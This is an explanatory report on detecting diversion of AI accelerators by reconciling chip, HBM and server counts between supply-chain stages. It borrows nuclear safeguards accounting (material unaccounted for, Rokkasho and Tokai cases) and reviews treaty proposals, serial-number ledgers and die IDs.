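# Cross-checking AI chip counts between supply-chain stages to detect diversion

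## How AI accelerators are made and what can be counted on the way

An AI accelerator is a finished package of processor and memory chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's B300 or Google's TPU. Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of them at a time. A government that wants to limit who can build such models, or to check another government's promises about them, therefore has good reason to track where the accelerators go. The United States already restricts their export to China, and several research groups have drafted international agreements under which inspectors would follow every new accelerator from the factory to the data centre.

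Several firms take part in making an accelerator. A foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, produces the processor. Memory makers supply the memory, a packaging line joins the two, and server makers build the result into computers. Each firm counts what it receives and what it ships. Cross-checking compares these counts. If the packaging line received enough memory for a million accelerators but reports shipping 900,000, the difference needs an explanation. The method is modelled on nuclear material accounting, in which inspectors add a plant's receipts to its opening stock, subtract what it shipped, lost and still holds, and ask the plant to explain any remainder.

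### From wafer to data centre

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which the foundry prints and etches the same circuit many times over. Each copy is a die. To keep the quantities concrete, suppose that a foundry devotes 50,000 wafers a year to one accelerator design and fits 62 dies on each, which makes 3.1 million dies. (These figures, and the ones that follow from them, are assumptions for illustration and describe no actual firm.)

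Many of those dies don't work. At wafer test, a machine touches fine probes to each die, runs electrical checks and records which ones pass. A saw then cuts the wafer apart, a step called dicing. If 65% of the dies are usable, 2,015,000 go forward and more than a million go to scrap or a lesser use. The natural unit to count changes here from the wafer to the good die, and the number of good dies depends on test results as well as a tally.

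High-bandwidth memory (HBM) arrives from elsewhere as a stack of memory dies, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, a data release from the research group Epoch AI, HBM rose from roughly half of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Firms seldom count their most expensive part carelessly, which is a reason to expect their HBM records to be reliable.

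Advanced packaging joins the dies and HBM stacks. In the version that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, calls CoWoS, the line mounts both on an interposer, a layer of fine wiring that connects them, and then fixes the assembly to a base called a substrate. A data-centre GPU of Nvidia's Blackwell generation has two large dies and eight HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*. With those quantities, the illustration's 2,015,000 good dies are enough for the line to start 1,007,500 packages, which need 8,060,000 stacks. If 97% of the packages survive packaging and final test, the line produces 977,275 accelerators.

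Server makers then mount the accelerators on boards and install the boards in servers. With eight accelerators per server, the year's output fills about 122,000 servers, which go to data centres run mostly by cloud and AI companies.

| Stage | Main firms | What to count | Illustrative year | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | Wafers | 50,000 | Foundry until sale, then chip designer |
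| Wafer test and dicing | TSMC, contract test firms | Good and bad dies | 2,015,000 good of 3,100,000 | Chip designer |
| HBM supply | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks | 8,060,000 | Memory maker until sale, then chip designer |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Packages started | 1,007,500 | Chip designer |
| Final test | TSMC, contract test firms | Accelerators passed | 977,275 | Chip designer |
| Board and server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell, Supermicro | Boards, servers | About 122,000 servers | Server maker, or the customer who supplied the parts |
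| Data centre | Cloud and AI companies | Installed accelerators, by serial number | Up to 977,275 | Data-centre operator or its customer |

The last column needs some care because the company holding the goods may not own them. A designer without its own chip factories, such as Nvidia, usually buys finished wafers from the foundry and stacks from the memory makers, and has both sent to a packager, which charges for its work and never owns the product. The packager's balance sheet may then show almost none of the dies and stacks in its building. Further along, some server makers buy accelerators and resell them inside servers, while others assemble parts that a cloud company has already paid for. The contracts are private and the pattern varies. Accounts meant to catch missing chips therefore have to track custody, meaning what entered and left each site, rather than ownership.

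Good dies are interchangeable for counting purposes, as are stacks. But a finished accelerator can carry a serial number, so from final test onward an inspector can check the location of a particular unit as well as the total count.

Counting at these stages looks practicable because so few firms do the upstream work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 percent. They also say that most AI chips use versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no current alternative to TSMC for packaging at comparable scale or yield, and they count only three HBM producers. The work is also concentrated in a few places. Tom's Hardware reported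 that all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity was in Taiwan, so a die made in Arizona travelled roughly 7,000 miles to be packaged. It also reported that all HBM in production came from plants in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan.

*The Closing Window* (2026) treats this concentration as an asset that governments should work to preserve, since fewer sources mean fewer places to monitor. But it applies to only one supply chain. China has a second, still emerging, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge already produces some notable AI chips, and even perfect records at TSMC would not cover it. The concentration also ends further downstream, where many firms build servers and far more buy them.

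### Diversion and undeclared production

Diversion means moving declared chips to an undeclared owner, place or use. It differs from undeclared production, which means making chips that never enter the accounts.

Diversion already happens on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 accelerator). The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. When a buyer resells complete servers, the upstream counts can agree even though the chips have been diverted, so detecting this kind of diversion requires counting chips at the data centre too.

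A small example shows why counts from more than one firm help. It reuses the illustrative year, assumes that no stage carries stock over between years, and compares an honest version of that year with two dishonest ones. In the first dishonest version, thieves take 10,000 finished accelerators between the packaging line and the server makers. In the second, the packaging line starts 10,000 extra packages and leaves them out of its reports.

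| Report | Honest year | 10,000 accelerators diverted | 10,000 extra packages started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory makers: HBM stacks shipped | 8,060,000 | 8,060,000 | 8,140,000 |
| Packaging line: accelerators shipped | 977,275 | 977,275 | 977,275 |
| Server makers: accelerators received | 977,275 | 967,275 | 977,275 |

The packaging line's report shows the same number in all three years, so an inspector could not tell the years apart from that report alone. Comparing it with the server makers' figure reveals the diversion. The server makers' figure of 967,275 is not enough by itself, because it could be the output of a slightly worse year. Undeclared production leaves those two reports in agreement, but the memory makers' count reveals it, because 80,000 stacks went into the building and did not come out in declared accelerators. The secret packages also need 20,000 dies, so there should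 be unreported wafers upstream, or good dies recorded as bad.

The packager could admit to starting the extra packages and claim that all 10,000 failed. Its reported yield would then fall from 97% to about 96%, a drop small enough to be plausible. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether chips were diverted, but it forces a cheating packager to tell a second lie, about yield, scrap or stock, which can be checked separately. A company that owns both stages may be able to adjust both counts together and avoid the second lie.

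Neither comparison helps if the whole chain is secret. Nuclear safeguards have had the same weakness. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no state that had diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection agreements for states without nuclear weapons. But the same system, designed for declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The weapons programmes involved all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon, but often because of a tip from an intelligence agency. An undeclared chip plant with its own undeclared memory supply would pose a similar problem, but it would be much harder to build. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert factories can't produce frontier AI chips today because of the size and complexity required.

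### Who has proposed tracking production

Baker was early in treating the two problems separately for chips, and sorted the possible violations by method. To detect a declared factory under-reporting its output, Baker listed instruments on the chipmaking machines, monitoring of the factory's material purchases, and continuous monitoring of whatever leaves the site. To detect extra machines hidden in a secret room, inspectors would check the building's layout. To find an entirely secret factory, they would use satellites, equipment suppliers' sales records and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites. To detect diversion, they would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. Baker offered the scheme to show that methods with nuclear precedents could do the job, and explicitly not as a policy recommendation.

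Several later proposals rely on registers and custody records. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that key producers register their facilities with a central verifier and document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. Inspectors would visit chip factories and audit their inventories. Scher and Thiergart rate factory inspection as highly feasible within a year, partly because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contains a similar plan, with a registry of production volumes and sales records from chipmakers and foundries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes such a system, but makes the latest recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. This gives each firm a reason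 to count carefully at every handover and to refuse to sign for goods it did not receive.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, focuses on a later stage, checking what computations a data centre runs. Their scheme also covers production and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, includes factory inspections, production tracking and a register of chip locations.

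The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the widest coverage. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of new chips from fabrication to installation in declared facilities. Monitoring would include HBM and logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, and production would stop wherever monitoring proved infeasible. Article V would require a register of chips in large clusters, with serial numbers where available, updated at least every 90 days. States would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

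In Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that auditors in the chip factories would make sure every new chip went to a data centre open to inspection by both countries, while a separate search traced nearly all the existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing the same month, endorse tracking every new accelerator from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. They consider this tracking technically sufficient today because governments could always fall back on halting production.

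Very little of this is reconciliation, in the sense of subtracting one firm's count from another's. Baker's monitoring of purchases would let an inspector compare a factory's materials with its declared output. This is the right kind of check, but it covers only one factory and leaves out the memory makers and the packaging line. Scher and Thiergart leave the details of tracking production "to future work". The draft treaty comes closest, because monitoring HBM and logic separately would produce the two sets of figures needed for the example above. But it leaves the methods to an annex that does not yet exist, and it does not specify that anyone should compare the two sets. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals and found chip production tracking in six of them, but they had no separate category for matching counts between stages.

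As far as public evidence goes, nobody operates such a system today. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of existing AI chips, apart from public estimates that were often very uncertain. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* criticises export rules for lacking reliable means of tracking where chips end up. Exporters do need licences for some customers, which partly supports Alexander's remark that something like Plan A's control over chip sales is already in place. But licensing determines who may buy chips, without adding up what the foundry, the memory makers and the packaging line each produced. The preparatory work also seems to be at an early stage. Friedman, a critic of Plan A, notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment classes core work on physical inspection and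 the integrity of reporting as not started or not on track.

The closest thing to a public account is Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of the logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM that the leading chip designers consumed from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025. These cover the right three inputs, but they are an outside researcher's estimates, not the firms' own declarations. The HBM series is in dollars, so comparing it with a number of packages requires assuming a price per stack. The estimates also do not cover the servers and racks that house the finished chips.

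## The accounting method taken from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, carried out its first field inspection in 1962. Bookkeeping is still the core of its work at the sites that governments declare. The plant operator measures the nuclear material and keeps the records, the government sends reports to the IAEA, and inspectors check the records and reports against their own measurements.

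### How inspectors check a plant's books

Each account covers one balance area, which the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines as an area where the operator can determine how much material is in every transfer in or out, and how much is inside when necessary. A plant may be one such area or several. If a process step involves trade secrets, the government can ask for a special area around it, so that the account only has to record what enters and leaves. Chipmakers would probably want the same arrangement.

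Inspectors take their readings at key measurement points, where the material is in a form that someone can measure. These are usually the entrances, the exits and the stores. Between stocktakes the operator keeps a running total, called the book inventory. Then, usually once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, which means measuring and listing everything on hand, and inspectors check a sample of the list. Subtracting the physical inventory from the book inventory gives the material unaccounted for (MUF):

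MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Receipts here cover every recorded increase, and shipments cover every recorded decrease, including waste that the operator has measured and discarded. A positive MUF means the stocktake found less material than the books show. Negative MUFs also occur and indicate an apparent gain.

MUF is calculated for a single area. When material moves between two areas, inspectors also look at the shipper-receiver difference. If the sender records 100 kg of uranium oxide in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the difference is 5 kg. In the chip example, comparing the packaging line's shipments with the server makers' receipts gives a shipper-receiver difference. Comparing the HBM stacks that enter the packaging line with the accelerators that leave it is closer to a MUF calculation.

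Seals and cameras save inspectors much remeasuring. If an inspector has measured and sealed a container, an intact seal a year later is good reason to think the contents are unchanged. Cameras record activity in rooms and doorways when no inspector is there. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, since it may have been broken by accident, so inspectors remeasure the contents. Seals and cameras can't cover some places. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, point to the pipes, valves, pumps and tanks of a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

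### Measurement error and the size of a bomb

Nobody can measure the plutonium in a tank of acid exactly, so an honest plant will almost never report a MUF of zero. How far from zero it is likely to fall depends on the errors in all four terms of the equation. If those errors are independent, the standard error of MUF is

σ(MUF) = √[σ²(opening stock) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing stock)]

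Random errors tend to cancel out over many measurements, but a systematic error, such as one from a badly calibrated scale, goes in the same direction every time, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it. The IAEA used operating experience from the 1970s to set the relative error it expects when a plant closes its material balance: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate waste stores.

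Whether such errors matter depends on how much material it takes to make a bomb. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It also sets timeliness goals for detecting a sudden diversion, based on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb components. The goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary, which allows longer periods in countries where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity.

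| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

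The same edition gives two standard detection probabilities for planning inspections, 90% and 20%, and the 2022 edition adds 50%. The false alarm probability, the chance that the statistics indicate a loss when nobody has diverted anything, is usually set at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. With the same instruments, raising the detection probability means accepting more false alarms. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many may start to ignore them or switch the system off.

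Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant shows how hard these goals are to meet. Its design calls for 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. Suppose, for illustration, that it opens the year with 300 kg in stock, receives 8,000 kg, ships or discards 7,850 kg and closes with 390 kg:

MUF = (300 + 8,000) − (7,850 + 390) = 60 kg

A 60 kg gap is seven and a half significant quantities. But a 1% standard error on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, so a plant with no diversion would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 45% of years. Inspectors who investigated every 60 kg shortfall would spend much of their time on false alarms.

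Suppose instead that they allow false alarms 5% of the time. If errors are normally distributed, the alarm threshold is then 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A theft has a 95% chance of crossing that threshold if it is another 1.645 standard errors larger, or 263 kg in total. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the general rule that the detectable loss is 3.29 times the relative error times the throughput. It also reports that Marvin Miller of MIT used this rule in 1990 to calculate a detectable loss of 246 kg for Rokkasho, which implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg. Both amounts are enough for more than 30 bombs. Stealing a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

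More frequent stocktakes make thefts easier to detect, at least sudden ones. The plant would process about 154 kg in a week, and by the same rule inspectors could detect a loss of roughly 5 kg, ignoring errors in measuring the stock itself. Miller argued for weekly balances for this reason. Kuperman and colleagues reply that a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator would have to estimate the material still in the pipes with less accurate instruments.

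A thief who knows the standard error can also take an amount small enough for the error to explain, without falsifying any records. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). An operator can instead reduce the MUF with entries that inspectors have not verified, such as waste or discards, which the agency calls "MUF tuners". A packager that secretly made accelerators and recorded the missing chips as yield losses would be doing the same thing.

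### Missing plutonium at Tokai

The plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, opened in 1988, and its operators soon noticed plutonium powder sticking to the equipment. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities. The operator could measure the powder in place, but with an error of about 15%. Lyman explains that even if all 69 kg was still in the equipment, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that someone had taken enough for a bomb.

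The agency asked the operator to cut open the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, and measure the powder directly. The operator refused. The Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the dispute public in 1994. Officials then confirmed that the plutonium had built up as dust in 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). The operator shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg, which could still be more than a significant quantity.

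Tokai's reprocessing plant had a larger gap. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that since 1977 the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than calculations of the used fuel's contents implied. This cumulative shipper-receiver difference was nearly 3% of everything the plant had processed. By April the government had attributed 106 kg of it to liquid waste, 12 kg to discarded fuel tubes and 29 kg to decay, as reported in The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The science ministry attributed the remaining 59 kg to the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor produces.

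The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency's own samples of the liquid waste had already shown in 1998 that the operator's declarations were inaccurate. Lyman is less satisfied, and asks how the government could give such exact figures for waste that is so hard to measure. There is no evidence of theft at either plant, but in both cases the explanation was material that the operator had measured badly, and it took years to settle. Scrap is the obvious place for the same problem to arise in a chip factory.

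The method did better at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, although it was slow there too. A leaking pipe spilled liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. Several of the safety detectors were out of order, and the first sign of the leak came in March 2005, eight months after it began, when the accountants noticed an unusual shipper-receiver difference.

### Iraq and the limits of declared accounts

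The IAEA knew about all of these plants. Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, had declared some research facilities at Tuwaitha, and inspectors visited them twice a year. The declared facilities were two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, and together they took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). The press speculated about secret work, but there was no hard information.

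After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found the enriched uranium fuel for the two reactors apparently intact. Iraq's declared accounts had been right, as far as anyone could tell, but the country had also been running a secret weapons programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in April 1991 Iraq still listed only the nuclear material it had declared before the war, and left out much larger amounts it had bought or made in secret.

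No improvement in measurement would have exposed this, because material that never enters the books can't leave a gap in them.

The IAEA responded with a reform programme in 1993 and, in 1997, the Model Additional Protocol, a template for an agreement that a country signs in addition to its existing one. The older agreements had led inspectors to concentrate on whether a country's declaration was correct, and the protocol was meant to help them also judge whether it was complete. Countries that adopt it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places, where they can swab surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material.

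Baker found no known major failure of the system that includes the protocol, but only a few known attempts at serious violations have tested the strongest arms-control systems. Lyman notes that the IAEA's director of safeguards conceded that the protocol was not enough to guarantee the discovery of every secret site.

### How far chips resemble nuclear material

Nuclear accountants treat whole objects and loose material differently. At most reactors, which the IAEA classes as item facilities, fuel arrives and leaves as intact assemblies, and inspectors count them and check their identity. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero there, and any other figure means something has gone wrong, even if only in the paperwork. Some MUF is normal in a bulk plant, which handles powders, liquids or gases.

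Finished accelerators are items, so an inspector can check serial numbers at random and needs no standard error. The IAEA has a formula for how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items on the list, D is the number missing, and β is the chance that the inspector is willing to take of picking none of the missing ones. Take the illustrative year's 977,275 accelerators and set β at 10%. If 10,000 are missing, a random sample of 225 is enough. If only 100 are missing, the sample has to be about 22,200. Checking items at random is therefore a cheap way to catch large diversions and an expensive way to catch small ones. (The arithmetic also assumes that the inspector can recognise a fake.)

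Wafer processing is more like a bulk plant, because nobody can calculate how many good dies should come out from the number of wafers going in. That depends on yield, and in the illustrative year one percentage point of yield is 31,000 dies. In a bulk plant, the plutonium in a tank is hard to measure. An inspector can count the 62 dies on a wafer exactly, but can't see whether a die in the scrap bin really failed its test. The operator runs the test and records the result, so the errors may not be random, and a standard error that assumes they are could make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

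Some nuclear plants handle both bulk material and countable items. A fuel factory, for example, takes in powder and ships finished assemblies, and the IAEA may put the two ends of the building in separate material balance areas. In the chip supply chain, the natural place for such a boundary is wafer test, where the foundry first learns which dies are good.

Chips also emit no identifying radiation. Nuclear inspectors can point a detector at a sealed container, or install one at a doorway to register material being carried out. Swipe samples from surfaces can show what a building handled in the past. None of this works for a tray of accelerators, which looks much like any other electronics. Chip inspectors would have to rely more on serial numbers, seals, searches at exits and perhaps switching on some of the chips.

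Continuous tracking of individual items would be easier to set up for finished accelerators than for nuclear material, because much of it is ordinary stock control. *Comprehensive nuclear material accounting* (Siegel, Steinbruner and Gallagher, 2014) proposes that nuclear authorities know the location and form of designated materials at all times, with a unique identifier on every item and book inventories updated daily. It describes this as a large reform that needs years of international effort.

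Lyman found in 2005 that the goal of detecting 8 kg of plutonium had not changed since 1990, and the 2022 glossary still lists it. An accelerator, however, loses much of its relative value within a few years as better ones appear, while the total stock keeps growing. A chip count therefore has to record each chip's model, and the number of missing chips considered serious has to be revised regularly.

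The IAEA's detection deadlines also don't transfer directly to chips. They allow for the work needed before stolen plutonium can go into a bomb, whereas a stolen accelerator already works. But training a large model takes thousands of accelerators, a building, a power supply and often months of computing, so there may be more time to find a stolen accelerator than the one month allowed for plutonium.

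### The case against nuclear analogies

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues against the nuclear comparison on the basis of three differences. AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important use of nuclear fission in world politics is the bomb. AI has no input that governments can keep from others as they can plutonium. And a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The commentary favors building on standards bodies and sector regulators, such as those for aviation and medicines.

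Counting AI chips takes the same work whether they are used to design drugs or missiles, and uranium has civilian uses as well. But because AI chips have so many uses, inspections would touch far more of the economy, which affects whether governments will agree to them. Baker, who defends a limited version of the nuclear analogy, accepts that countries are probably less willing to tolerate costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while AI security is a low priority. However, Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be about the same as, or less than, what countries already accept for nuclear inspections.

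The second objection is partly about accounting. The commentators cite the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China as proof that chips are hard to control. That smuggling took place without any system of matched accounts, and Epoch AI's range for it is so wide because nobody was keeping count, so it supports the case for accounts at least as much as the case against them. The commentators' argument that the present concentration of chipmaking is temporary is stronger, because chip accounts would not reveal a complete supply chain outside the system, just as nuclear accounts did not reveal Iraq's undeclared programme. They also point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, so the same number of missing chips becomes more serious each year. People can also copy a trained model without moving any chips, which no hardware account would register.

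The third objection affects the method most directly. The IAEA can treat 8 kg of plutonium as significant because it is roughly enough for one bomb, but there is no number of accelerators at which a country suddenly acquires AI. Small errors are therefore easier to tolerate for chips. 1% of Rokkasho's plutonium is enough for ten bombs, while 1% of the illustrative year's accelerators is about 9,800 chips, which would be useful to a smuggler but would not amount to a new kind of weapon. Governments would also have to negotiate a significant quantity for chips, because inspectors can't derive one from physics.

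## Setting up the accounts and the records each stage must supply

Setting up a chip account requires the same initial decisions as setting up a nuclear material account. Someone has to define the balance areas, establish what each one holds on the first day, choose how often to balance the accounts, and list the events that staff must record.

### Areas, opening stock and reporting dates

Boundaries between accounts are easiest to draw where goods already change hands, because both firms count the goods there to bill or pay. In the illustrative chain, this gives separate accounts for the foundry, the memory makers, the test house, the packaging line, the server makers and the data centres. TSMC may do several of these jobs itself, but it should still keep an account for each. A single account would record only wafers going in and accelerators coming out, with the uncertain yield at wafer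 test in between. An error of one percentage point in that yield equals 15,500 packages, enough to hide the loss of 10,000 packages at a later step where the counts could have been exact. Warehouses need accounts too, since a chip designer may store HBM for months before the packager needs it.

The opening stock deserves more suspicion than any later figure because there is no earlier balance to check it against. Suppose the packaging line holds 200,000 HBM stacks on the first day but declares only 120,000, leaving enough for the 10,000 secret packages in the earlier example. If the packager has also hidden the dies, it can build those packages at any time without creating a gap in the accounts, which never included the parts. Inspectors can make this harder by comparing the declared stock with the memory makers' shipping records from before the start date. They can also have every site count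 on the same day, so that nobody can move a pallet between sites and have it counted twice.

For finished accelerators, the opening inventory is a much bigger job, because so many are already in use and some owners bought theirs from smugglers. Scher and Thiergart would begin with owners' own reports and physical inspections, then use cameras to check that the declared chips stay where they are. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread a training run over many sites. Scher and colleagues would also have intelligence agencies and police examine supply-chain records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Their draft would ban clusters above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored facilities, and that threshold is a natural lower limit for requiring a data centre to keep an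 account.

None of these methods will find every old chip, so it seems sensible to keep the existing stock in a separate account with a wide margin of error. This keeps its uncertainty out of the account of new production.

As with nuclear stocktakes, a shorter reporting period can catch theft earlier but requires counting goods that are still in process. The US foundry rule discussed below uses quarters and gives firms a further month to report, so the government may not learn of a 1 February shipment until 31 May. A reasonable compromise would be to log each handover within a few days and reconcile the totals every quarter. Even then, the accelerators counted in a quarter will not be made from the wafers counted in that quarter, because production takes months.

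Making a chip takes more than 1,400 steps, according to Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026), but staff don't need to record most of them, because they change neither the number of units nor who holds them. The account needs arrivals, dispatches, test results, scrapping, returns, discovered losses and changes of model name. It also needs a record of every time staff split or merge a lot, the batch of wafers or parts that moves through a factory together. If half a lot leaves under a new number and nobody records the connection, the old lot appears to have lost half its contents. Siemens, which sells software for keeping such records, names lot splits as a point where factories lose track of chips.

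The table gives a minimum record for each stage. Every quantity needs a date, a chip design or model, and a lot or serial number.

| Stage | Receipts | Output | Losses | Stock | Next recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Blank wafers, by supplier | Finished wafers | Broken and rejected wafers | Blank, part-processed and finished wafers | Test house |
| Memory maker | Memory wafers from its own plants | HBM stacks, by type | Rejected stacks | Finished stacks and those in assembly | Packaging line or designer's warehouse |
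| Test house | Wafers, later packages | Good dies, later accelerators that pass | Failed dies and packages, and where they went | Tested and untested units | Packaging line, later server maker |
| Packaging line | Good dies, HBM stacks, substrates | Completed packages | Dies and stacks in failed packages | Loose parts and part-built packages | Test house |
| Server maker | Accelerators | Servers, with the accelerators in each | Damaged and returned accelerators | Loose accelerators, boards, unsold servers | Data centre or reseller |
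| Data centre | Servers and spare accelerators | Accelerators removed and sent away | Failed, destroyed or missing accelerators | Installed and spare accelerators | Repairer, buyer or recycler |

The sender and receiver should record the same shipment number so an inspector can pair their entries. They should make corrections as new entries and leave the old ones in place. Otherwise, a firm could wait to see the next stage's figures and quietly change its own to match.

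### Totals and serial numbers

A firm can fill in most of that table with either totals or a ledger that lists every unit. Totals and ledgers detect different violations, as four examples in the illustrative chain show.

| Violation | Accounts kept by totals | Ledger of serial numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 accelerators disappear between final test and the server makers | Gap of 10,000 | The same gap, plus the identity and last holder of each missing unit |
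| Someone swaps 1,000 new accelerators for old ones | No gap | Mismatch, if the receiver reads the electronic IDs |
| A data centre sells servers and keeps reporting them | No gap until someone recounts | An inspector can ask to see particular units, and police can trace a seized one |
| The packager makes 10,000 extra accelerators and never enters them | 80,000 HBM stacks missing | No gap |

Serial ledgers do better in the first three rows and fail in the last. If a packager lists 977,275 accelerators and hides another 10,000, inspectors can check entries from the list for years and find every chip where it should be. They would discover the hidden chips only by coming across one that was not on the list. Comparing the list with the memory makers' total would reveal them, as in the earlier example, so inspectors with a ledger of finished accelerators still need totals from the stages before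 it.

Totals also take much less work to report. Each site has to supply perhaps a few dozen figures a quarter, most of which it already has for its own purposes. A ledger for the illustrative year needs 977,275 accelerator entries, plus almost 9.8 million more to link each accelerator to its two dies and eight HBM stacks. A computer can store that easily, but somebody has to read the numbers correctly at every handover, and a ledger reveals more to outsiders about a firm's customers.

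Some of the expense depends on the method. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older practice in which employees watched a production run and followed the sealed crates to their destination. It calls this costly, open to abuse and completely unwieldy for products that combine dies from several sources. It also reports that Infineon, a German chipmaker, calculated in 2020 that adding location tracking to a microcontroller by programming and testing it in secure rooms at a subcontractor would raise the price from $2 to $5, so it put a cryptographic key in each chip at the factory instead. An extra $3 is too much for a $2 chip, but an H100 cost about $31,000 at Scher and colleagues' prices. Secure handling would surely cost more than $3 for an accelerator, but the higher price leaves far more room for it.

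The best arrangement is probably to record totals for wafers and loose parts, and to use serial numbers from final test onward. However, each die also has its own identity, which many chipmakers already record.

### The ID burned into a die

Many chips carry an electronic chip ID, a number stored permanently in the silicon. The IEEE 1149.1-2013 standard set a general format for these IDs and for programming and reading them (Electronic Products & Technology, 2017). A basic ID records the die's position on its wafer, so that engineers can trace a failure in a finished product back to where the die was made. Firms have a commercial reason to keep these records, and they tend to maintain records that help them raise their yield.

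Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit die ID that holds the lot number, the wafer number and the die's X and Y coordinates. The company programs it during the chip's first test. Microchip's *Signature* describes a serial number that contains the same elements and cannot be rewritten or erased.

Before packaging, the test machine usually writes the ID by blowing tiny fuses on the die. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, explains that an inspector could later read the ID without opening the package, by connecting a standard adapter to the chip's test port, a set of four or five pins on the circuit board. Blown fuses can't be reset, so an attacker could spoil the ID by blowing more of them, but couldn't change it to an ID of their choice without exposing the die and rebuilding its circuits with a focused ion beam. Even then, a laboratory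 might notice that someone had repackaged the chip.

Reading the IDs of installed accelerators may be less convenient than this suggests. An inspector would normally have to take a server out of service to reach the pins, and manufacturers often lock test ports on finished products to protect their secrets. Software can read the ID on some chips, including Microchip's, but a data centre's operator controls the software and could make it report a false ID.

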